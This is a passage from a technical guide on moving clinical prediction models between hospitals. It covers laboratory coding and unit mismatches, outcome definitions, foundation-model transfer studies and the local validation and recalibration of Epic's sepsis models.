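Most American hospitals label laboratory tests with LOINC, an international catalogue of more than 104,000 codes. Two hospitals that use it can still give the same test different codes, partly because the codes are so specific. Each code specifies the substance, the property measured, the timing, the specimen, the type of scale and sometimes the method. Glucose in blood has the code 2339-0 when the laboratory reports its mass and 15074-8 when it reports moles, so a hospital that switches from mass to moles should change the code too.

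The other reason is that people assign the codes locally. Laboratory systems have their own codes, and *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers* explains that each institution has to map these to LOINC itself. The person doing the mapping may see only the name "glucose", with the specimen and method stored elsewhere. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson cite earlier studies in which 6% to 19% of tests could not be matched to a code because correct information was missing.

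*Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes used at five American medical centres with those the test manufacturers recommended. Of 331 tests, 136 (41%) had a different code. Excluding COVID-19 tests, one centre differed on 106 of 197 tests and another on none of 29. Where the codes differ, a query written for the manufacturer's code would miss the centre's results, though the mismatch does not show which code was the worse choice.

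If a hospital records creatinine under a code the model doesn't look for, the model treats those patients as untested. If its preprocessing then gives untested patients a normal value, someone with failing kidneys will look healthy. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* describes this coding problem at German university hospitals. Several codes can stand for creatinine, so the researchers had to check which ones each hospital supplied and adapt their lists before every analysis. A hospital adopting a model should ask its laboratory for every code it has ever used for each test, including retired ones.

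### Values that arrive too late

A research database holds the complete record of a hospital stay, but a model in use has only the data recorded so far. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes after discharge, but a database may date them to the day of admission. A blood sample taken at 6:00 may have no result until 7:30. Analysts who use the sampling time in their tests leak information, because the model receives the result before it would be available in practice.

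Sun and colleagues designed their German system around this difference. After each new patient event, such as a laboratory result, the EHR sent the patient's current record to the prediction software, which logged the record and the score. The team had trained the models on partial as well as complete records and had removed inputs that revealed the diagnosis. At the end of the first day, the average AUROC was almost the same in live use as on past records. The loss was larger at one hospital, where the delirium model's AUROC was 0.853 on past records and 0.809 in live use.

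Before anyone acts on the scores, a hospital can keep the same kind of log by running the model silently for a few weeks and storing every input. It can then compare these inputs with the research database's values for the same patients at the same times. Inputs that are often empty in the log but filled in the database arrive too late for the model to use.

The two systems can also use different names for the same things. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) described the same patients' records at SickKids in Toronto with both standard research terms and the terms in the hospital's own data warehouse. The research version had 19,686 distinct event descriptions and the local version had 523,724, but only two appeared in both. Analysts who map the research copy may therefore have to redo much of the work for the live data.

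### Rebuilding the label

To test the model locally, the hospital needs to know which of its past patients had the outcome, under the developers' definition. Definitions can differ widely. For acute kidney injury, a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours is one of the signs sufficient for diagnosis under the international KDIGO criteria. Sun and colleagues instead trained their live models on diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which depend on whether a doctor noticed the injury and recorded it.

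Staff judgments and diagnosis codes also sometimes disagreed. At one of the three hospitals, users marked 37 of 134 kidney injury alerts as false. Twenty of those patients had already gone home and received their codes, and four of the 20 had a code for kidney injury. Judging the model by staff opinion would therefore give a different result from judging it by the codes. The definition of sepsis likewise affects how accurate a sepsis model appears.

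Unit errors can corrupt the label as well as the inputs. The KDIGO threshold for a rise in creatinine is 0.3 mg/dL, or 26.5 µmol/L. If the software applies 0.3 to results in µmol/L, almost any rise between two tests counts as kidney injury. Analysts should compare the local outcome rate with the developers' rate, and have a clinician read some charts from patients labeled with and without kidney injury.

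### Comparing distributions

Analysts should compare the converted inputs with the developers' figures before running the model. The type of difference often points to its cause. A median about 88 times too high for creatinine, or 18 times too low for glucose, indicates a unit error. Two separate peaks in a test's distribution suggest that two units are mixed together. A test that is missing for 60% of patients, against 5% at the original hospital, may have a second code that the query missed. Plotting the same figures by month can show when a laboratory changed its codes.

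Some differences between hospitals will be real. A children's hospital, for example, should have lower creatinine values than a general one. Analysts should trace each large difference back to the records before correcting it, because a conversion that forces the numbers to match could erase a true difference between patients.

### What OMOP, FHIR and MEDS solve

Three widely used standards reduce this work, but none of them removes it.

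| Standard | What it is | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMOP | A common data model for research databases, with a shared vocabulary | Each kind of fact has a set place, and local codes map to standard ones | Mapping errors, and differences in what staff record |
| FHIR | A format for exchanging records between systems | The EHR can send inputs to a model and receive its score | Senders may still choose different codes and units |
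| MEDS (Medical Event Data Standard) | A plain list of events, each with a patient, a time, a code and sometimes a number | The same machine learning software can run on many datasets | The codes keep whatever meaning they had in the source |

*Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* reports that hospitals sharing a FHIR format for laboratory results still used it differently. Some entered words under codes meant for numbers, often to mark a failed measurement, and they marked failures in different ways. A program expecting a number could discard or misread these entries.

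Converting records to OMOP and MEDS does not guarantee that a foundation model can use them. *PORTER* converted the SickKids data and MIMIC-IV to OMOP and then to MEDS, but a SickKids network with a fixed code list still lost 69% of the MIMIC-IV events, much as in *Tokenization Tradeoffs*. The list combined each test with a range of values, and many of the combinations in MIMIC-IV had never occurred at SickKids. Gupta and colleagues did better with the public Stanford network described earlier, matching 79.4% of MIMIC-IV events to its code list.

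### The Stanford network in Pavia

Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used the same Stanford network at the Maugeri hospital in Pavia, Italy. They converted the hospital's records to OMOP, but the records contained hundreds of thousands of distinct concepts, while the network's list had only 26,249 codes by the team's count. When a code was not on the list, the software searched the OMOP vocabulary's table of relationships between concepts for an equivalent or a more general parent, going up as many as three levels. For example, a code for kidney injury caused by contrast dye might become plain acute kidney injury. The team stopped at three levels because higher ones become too general to be informative.

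This covered 98% of diagnosis codes, 75% of procedures, 69% of laboratory tests and 36% of drugs. Nicora and colleagues attribute the low drug coverage to the detail of drug catalogues and to differences between European and American standards. The percentages do not measure how much meaning was kept, since a code counts as covered even if its match is three levels up the hierarchy. The share of codes covered can also differ from the share of recorded events covered, because some codes are used far more than others. In this case, 55 of the 3,490 diagnosis codes made up half of all recorded diagnoses, so a hospital should calculate both shares.

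The team then converted the records to MEDS, ran the network unchanged and trained local models on its output to predict length of stay. The data covered 81,371 stays between 2012 and 2025. These models used everything recorded up to midnight on the day of admission, including earlier stays at the hospital. For comparison, the team also trained models on counts of each patient's codes. R² is the share of the variation in length of stay, on a logarithmic scale, that a model explains.

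| Department | Median stay, days | Best R², network | Best R², code counts | Median error in days, network | Median error in days, code counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.705 | 0.685 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Surgery | 2 | 0.569 | lower | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| General | 6 | 0.599 | similar | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Rehabilitation | 22 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Oncology | 7 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The overall R² is higher than the R² within any department because length of stay differs so much between departments. A model explains much of the variation by predicting stays of weeks for rehabilitation patients and days for surgical patients. A simple regression on age, sex, department and recent admissions reached an R² of 0.5.

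The network's overall advantage over code counts was small and depended on how many admissions a patient had. Among patients with a single admission, the best R² was 0.797 with the network and 0.726 with counts. Among those with several admissions, whose stays made up more than half of the test set, counts did better (0.679 against 0.618). This is surprising, since a network that processes a patient's history in order should gain most from a long one. When the team trained on older stays and tested on those from the pandemic onward, the network did somewhat better, with an R² of 0.65 against 0.608 for counts.

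The comparison may also favor the network, because the count models could use only those codes from earlier stays that were kept in the conversion to Stanford's list, which a model built in Pavia does not need. Full drug records might have helped the count models, especially in oncology, where treatment schedules largely determine the stay. Nicora and colleagues conclude that the network transfers across continents when the data are prepared with standards such as OMOP and MEDS, but they consider the errors too large for clinical use. Their results support the narrower claim that, after careful mapping, the unchanged network was about as useful as counting codes, and the hospital still needed its own patients' outcomes to train the final model.

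### Describing events in words

*PORTER* works from descriptions of events, so it doesn't need a fixed code list. A small language model trained on biomedical terms converts each description into a vector, and a network pretrained at SickKids processes the sequence of vectors. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) uses a similar design to train one model across hospitals with different record structures.

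*PORTER* first tested a change of names alone, by describing the same SickKids patients in the hospital's own terms. The model's average AUROC over 74 tasks was 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a network trained on the local terms from the start. In Boston, over 36 tasks, *PORTER* averaged 0.823. The network with the fixed code list averaged 0.810 even though it had lost 69% of the events, so missing codes reduced accuracy less than that percentage suggests. A network trained in Boston scored 0.848, which means better translation closed only about a third of the gap between the fixed-list network and the locally trained one.

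Numbers need separate treatment, because writing test results into the descriptions as text gave a Boston average of 0.801, no better than leaving them out (0.804). *PORTER* instead converts each result to its position within the laboratory's reference range, where 0 is the lower limit and 1 the upper. A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL with a range of 0.6 to 1.2 becomes 0.67, and so does the same level reported as 88.4 µmol/L with a range of 53 to 106. This removes the unit problem as long as the record includes the range. Without a range, *PORTER* takes the natural logarithm of one plus the raw number and divides it by 7, so the same blood sample becomes 0.10 in mg/dL and 0.64 in µmol/L.

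### Summaries written by a language model

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, went further and had a language model write a short clinical summary of an intensive care patient's whole record, covering 48 hours of measurements and treatments. A second language model turned the summary into a vector, and a small network used the vector to make the predictions. Neither language model had any extra training.

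The team trained the small network on MIMIC-IV or on HiRID, the Swiss database, and tested it on patients from a third hospital system without using any outcomes from that system. The method ranked first or tied for first in all ten comparisons. For deaths in hospital, its AUROC was 0.72 whichever database it was trained on, against 0.50 for the same network trained on hourly values with the gaps filled in. In an appendix, however, a different conventional network trained on hourly values reached 0.719, so the summaries' advantage on this task depended largely on which network they were compared with. With 16 labelled patients from the new hospital, the method's AUROC rose to 0.79 for the HiRID model and 0.75 for the MIMIC-IV model.

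Summarising the records helped mainly when the model moved to another hospital. Converting the full text directly into a vector often worked best within one hospital but usually worked worst across hospitals. The summaries were also much shorter, averaging 234 tokens (word fragments) instead of 6,107. The whole process cost about $0.70 per 1,000 patient records with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

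The experiment does not show that a language model can replace the mapping work, because intensive care clinicians had already helped to match the variables in all three databases. The model therefore received clear names such as "Creatinine" and "Heart Rate". The published examples also contain mistakes. The input for one patient listed creatinine as 103 with no unit, and the summary described it as high. If the unit was µmol/L, that equals 1.17 mg/dL, which is normal for many men. The summary also described a urea nitrogen of 5.6 as slightly elevated, although that is normal in mmol/L and low in mg/dL. It reported that the patient's consciousness score fell after reaching 14, but every later score was also 14.

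In another summary of the same patient, the language model expanded "PS" to pressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It probably means pressure support, a ventilator setting, because the database records pressors separately. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a hospital using this method should have clinicians check a sample of summaries against the records. Ji and colleagues also consider the method suitable only for research unless the hospital can run the language model on its own computers or through a service that meets privacy rules.

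## Testing a model at the receiving hospital

Correct inputs do not guarantee useful predictions, so the hospital next has to measure how the model performs on its own patients. The best-studied case is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Hundreds of American hospitals run one of Epic's two sepsis models, and independent tests have found AUROCs from near chance to above 0.9. Differences between hospitals, model versions and test designs each explain part of that range.

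### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model was a regression that rescored every patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 183 of the 843 patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped those patients most.

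The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the lower accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and set the onset as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

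Epic replied that the team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts, but it would not have changed the AUROC, and the model would have missed more cases than the two-thirds it already missed.

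*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports a later study of the same model at nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the AUROC for each hospital in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of stays), and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the least (under 5%). A hospital in this group could not have relied on Epic's figure or on another hospital's.

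### Running the model silently

In a silent test, the model scores current patients from live data, and the software stores the scores without showing them to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of Epic's second sepsis model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes.

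A silent test reveals inputs that arrive too late, and it also keeps alerts from changing the outcome used to judge the model. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, a patient with an ordinary infection may meet this definition, and the alert then counts as correct. An alert can also lead to treatment that prevents organ damage, and it then counts as a false alarm.

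Hospitals that already depend on alerts may be unable to switch them off for a test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the results may be slightly biased in the new model's favor. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large bias unlikely.

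### Fixing the outcome definition

The hospital should write down its definition of the outcome before anyone looks at the scores. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores from 198,494 encounters against three common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ failure. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to grade hospitals, combines signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

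| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model ranked patients best under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, although it was trained on Sepsis-3 labels. The precision–recall measure, which rises with the number of cases, was highest for Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues also checked their automated labels against 35 patients' charts. A hospital should test a model with the definition that matches what its staff will do about an alert, and add the developers' definition if it wants to compare its results with the developers' results.

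No local test can correct for sepsis cases that everyone missed, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients whom doctors suspected and treated. The missed patients go into the data as healthy.

### Excluding predictions that come too late

Suppose a patient has a low score at 8:00. At 10:00 a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, at 10:15 the score rises above the threshold, and at 13:00 the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. If the analyst counts every score up to 13:00, the model appears to detect sepsis almost three hours early, but if the analyst counts only scores from before the doctor's first order, the model misses this patient.

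The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test of the first Epic sepsis model on 77,000 adults. Dutta and colleagues report that the model's AUROC in this test fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers kept only predictions made before treatment began.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first model's alerts were also late in two Houston emergency departments. Half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. Sepsis began within six hours after 7.6% of the 7,183 alerts. This PPV rises to 31.4% if an alert counts as correct when the patient had sepsis at any point in the stay, even before the alert.

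Version 2 holds up much better. When Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the cutoff from the onset of sepsis to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss, but in one of their analyses, which discarded every score after the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision–recall curve rose in that analysis, so the cutoff probably also changed which patients were included.

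Excluding patients from a test can remove many of the cases the model is meant to detect. Epic advises ignoring version 2's scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among Michigan's remaining patients therefore means the model detects at most 42% of all its sepsis cases. An alert might have added little for the excluded patients, because they were already ill on arrival, but a hospital should report how many it excluded.

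### Ranking at four health systems

The test by Wong, Currey and colleagues covered 227,091 encounters. Before the test, each site had fine-tuned version 2, a model made of decision trees, on its own past patients. The researchers then set the threshold at each site to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
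| Sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Median warning before onset, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 2 beat the first model, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at every site. It matched or exceeded Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86 at every site except Michigan, where it fell just short.

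Anyone can check the PPVs with the formula from the start of this subject. For Michigan,

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 = 13%.

The prevalence has to come from the same patients as the sensitivity. Michigan's prevalence before exclusions was 5.9%, and using it in the formula would give 18%.

Sepsis that begins in the emergency department seems easier to predict than sepsis that begins later in a stay. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, but fewer than half did at Michigan and Oregon, which are both specialist referral centres.

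The AUROC also depends on which patients are included in the test. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Including such visits raises the AUROC because a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

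### Calibration

Version 2 produces a score from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between score and observed risk was 0.05 for Sepsis-3, which is large given that only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis. Before staff read a score as a risk, the analyst should divide the scores into bands and record how many patients in each band had sepsis.

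A model can also keep ranking patients about as well for years while its calibration gets worse. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died.

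### Counting patients or predictions

A model that rescores patients every 15 minutes produces dozens of predictions in one stay, so the analyst has to decide whether to evaluate it per prediction or per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) does both for version 2 of the sepsis model, which ran silently and without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston.

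One evaluation of a sepsis model first used a single score per stay. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and the PPV at a threshold of 25 was 14.5%. The evaluation then took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

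Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alarms that patients with sepsis set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so they had fewer chances to set off a false alarm.

Results from the second method also depend on how the AUROC is calculated. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored every prediction separately and found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. Telling these patients apart is harder, which may explain part of the difference, along with the lack of local tuning. In both studies, PPVs were only 2% to 4% over these short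 periods.

A hospital should report both per-stay and per-prediction results. The per-stay result shows whether the model ever flags a patient in time. The per-prediction result is closer to what a nurse needs to know, which is how likely the patient now on the screen is to develop sepsis soon.

### Choosing the threshold and counting alerts

Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, according to Tuttle and colleagues. Among the four health systems, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. A hospital could not have determined the right threshold from another hospital's results.

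Dutta and colleagues tried the score threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity. For all encounters, that threshold was 9, which caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of patients, with a PPV of 11.4%. For patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 18, which caught 69% of sepsis cases and flagged 36% of patients.

This balance ignores how rare sepsis is and the burden of false alerts. A PPV of 11.4% means nearly eight false alerts for every correct one. By net benefit, a threshold of 9 is better than no alerts only if the hospital would accept at least that many. If staff will tolerate nine false alerts per correct one, the net benefit is about 0.003, equivalent to finding three patients with sepsis per 1,000 encounters with no false alerts. If they will tolerate only four, the net benefit is negative and the hospital would do better to leave the model off.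 No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

Ward managers can more easily judge the number of alerts a day. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 encounters a day, calculated from the dates and totals that Wong, Currey and colleagues report. At 60% sensitivity, the model would flag about 50 patients a day at Michigan, of whom six or seven would develop sepsis. At MetroHealth it would flag about 14, of whom three would develop sepsis. A team that can assess 15 patients a day could follow up every alert at MetroHealth but fewer than a third at Michigan.

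The hospital can record the alerts per day, sensitivity, PPV and median warning time at several thresholds. Clinicians can then choose the lowest threshold whose alerts they have the staff to answer, provided the net benefit at that threshold is positive.

These counts include only each patient's first alert. To limit repeats, many hospitals mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after one fires. At the four health systems, a simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis. The silent test should therefore use the muting rule that the hospital plans to use.

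### Subgroups

One threshold can work very differently in different groups of patients. At a threshold of 25, Tuttle and colleagues found large differences by age.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 (0.7%) | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 (2.7%) | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 (7.0%) | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

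The model missed nearly two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis and flagged about a third of all patients over 69. PPV was highest in the youngest group, even though sepsis was rarest there, because few young patients without sepsis reached the threshold. A hospital could set a lower threshold for younger patients, but the sensitivity estimate for that group comes from only 54 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

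Performance differed little by sex or race in that study. At the four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, but saw no sign of a separate disadvantage by age, sex, race or ethnicity. These results don't rule out every kind of unfairness. If doctors are slower to suspect sepsis in some group, the label will miss those cases, so the model will appear to do no worse for that group.

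### How many events the test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of patients who have the outcome, however many others are in the test. If s is the sensitivity and E is the number of patients with sepsis, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/E).

The table applies this to a sensitivity of 60%, at a hospital with 5,000 admissions a year of whom 4% develop sepsis.

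| Sepsis cases | Confidence interval | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 3 months |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 6 months |
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 1 year |
| 400 | 55% to 65% | 2 years |

With 100 cases, the minimum under the old rule of thumb, the hospital could also estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20%, enough to notice an error like EuroSCORE's. It would need more cases to check calibration across the whole range of scores, and more for each subgroup it wants to examine separately. Dutta and colleagues calculated their minimum sample size in advance, as Riley and colleagues recommend.

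A small hospital can still detect poor performance with 50 cases. If a model with a claimed sensitivity of 60% detects only a third of them, the confidence interval runs from about 20% to 46%, which is enough to reject the claim. Confirming good performance takes more cases, which the hospital can get by running the model on older records. It can use a shorter silent run to check that live inputs give the same scores.

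### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models do transfer well. Duke University has run a neural network called Sepsis Watch since November 2018, trained on its own patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

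This is strong evidence that the model ranks emergency patients well years later and in another state. But useful alerts were hardest to get at the site with the highest AUROC, a standalone emergency department. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, when the threshold was set to give a PPV of 20%, the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department and 27% at the standalone one.

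The test also left out some of the steps above. The researchers, many of them from Duke, replayed old records instead of running the model live. They stopped counting predictions when a patient met the sepsis criteria, not when doctors first acted, so some warnings may have come after treatment had started. They also used Duke's own label, which makes the AUROC hard to compare with those of Epic's models.

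The alert counts are uncertain too. For the largest department, one part of the earlier version gives 7 alerts a day at a PPV of 20%, and another gives 29 a day at a somewhat higher sensitivity. With about 166 visits a day and sepsis in 3.4% of them, catching 76% of cases at a PPV of 20% would take roughly 20 alerts a day. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial with front-line clinicians before anyone sets the threshold.

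### Pooled results for Epic's models

Patel and colleagues combined 22 external studies of Epic's prediction tools. The table covers the five tools with more than one study.

| Tool | Sites | Pooled AUROC | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 15 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 11 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
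| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The pooled figure was below Epic's in every row, though only slightly for deterioration. At least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites and studies, not chance, so the average is a poor guide to the result at any one hospital. The evidence in the sepsis row is also narrow, because nine of its eleven results come from the nine-hospital study and the other two from Michigan.

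Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies largely tested first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system test of version 2. This is a fair response for the current sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run any of these models silently first and to budget for continued monitoring.

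### Local or external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that the field relies on the wrong test. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. The field then treats a good result on one or two of these datasets as proof that the model is safe everywhere. Like Futoma and colleagues, they do not expect a model that depends on local practice to transfer, and they would want an explanation if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They propose testing the model at each hospital before it goes live and at intervals afterwards. Their proposal includes a silent period, whose data the hospital can also use for fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes on those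 data needs new patients for the final test.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues agree with Collins and colleagues that no model is ever validated once and for all. Unlike Youssef and colleagues, they want more external validation of promising models at many sites, to measure how much performance varies. They also recommend a local test.

Researchers tested a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, and they estimated that it would fall between 0.63 and 0.87 at a new site. The estimated range for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital considering this model would therefore know in advance that it would probably rank patients by risk tolerably well, but that it could predict about four times as many deaths as actually occur.

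The history of the sepsis models supports both local and external testing. Michigan could not have found its threshold of 14, or Emory its threshold of 37, from an external study. But hundreds of hospitals were using the first Epic model, and it took one hospital's published test in 2021 to alert the rest. Many small hospitals will never collect enough cases for a precise test of their own. External results from many sites are the best guide to which models to test locally and what to expect, but the decision to switch a model on should depend on the local result.

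## Adjusting a transferred model to local patients

If a model performs poorly in a hospital's local test, the hospital can often keep most of it and correct only the part that does not fit its patients. The options range from leaving the model unchanged to rebuilding it. Each option in the table can correct more than the one above it, but requires estimating more numbers, and so needs data from more local patients.

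| Option | What the hospital estimates | What it needs | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as is | Nothing | The model's scores | Any error the local test finds |
| Move the threshold | One cutoff | Scores and outcomes for local patients | Wrong probabilities, poor ranking |
| Correct the intercept | One number | The local outcome rate, or scores and outcomes | Predictions that are too extreme, poor ranking |
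| Correct the intercept and slope | Two numbers | Scores and outcomes, with about 100 events | Poor ranking |
| Re-estimate some weights | Two numbers, plus one for each weight | The original weights, and every input for local patients | Missing information that no input carries |
| Fine-tune a network | Up to all of its weights | The network itself, and labelled patients for training, tuning and testing | A poor label, missing information |
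| Rebuild | Everything | As much data as any new model | Outcomes that the inputs cannot predict |

Analysts should first rule out input errors, so that they do not adjust the model to fit incorrect data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, advises measuring a model's performance on the new patients before updating it. Analysts should then test any adjustment on later patients.

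### Moving the threshold

Using a model unchanged makes sense when local testing shows no error large enough to change decisions. In a new epidemic it may be the only option, because the hospital has no local cases to learn from.

If the model ranks patients well but raises too many or too few alerts, the hospital can move the threshold. The analyst looks at local patients who had the event and sets the threshold at the score that the desired share of them reached. With 100 such patients and a target sensitivity of 85%, the new threshold is the 85th highest score. This method needs only the scores from the model, so it works even for a vendor's product that the hospital cannot inspect or change. Moving the threshold does not correct the probabilities shown on the screen.

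### Correcting the intercept

If the predictions are too high or too low throughout, the hospital can add a constant to every patient's log odds:

logit(p′) = a + logit(p).

Here p is the original prediction and p′ the corrected one. Suppose that 10% of patients had the event where the developers built the model, and 5% have it at the new hospital. If nothing else differs, the constant is

a = logit(0.05) − logit(0.10) = −2.944 + 2.197 = −0.75.

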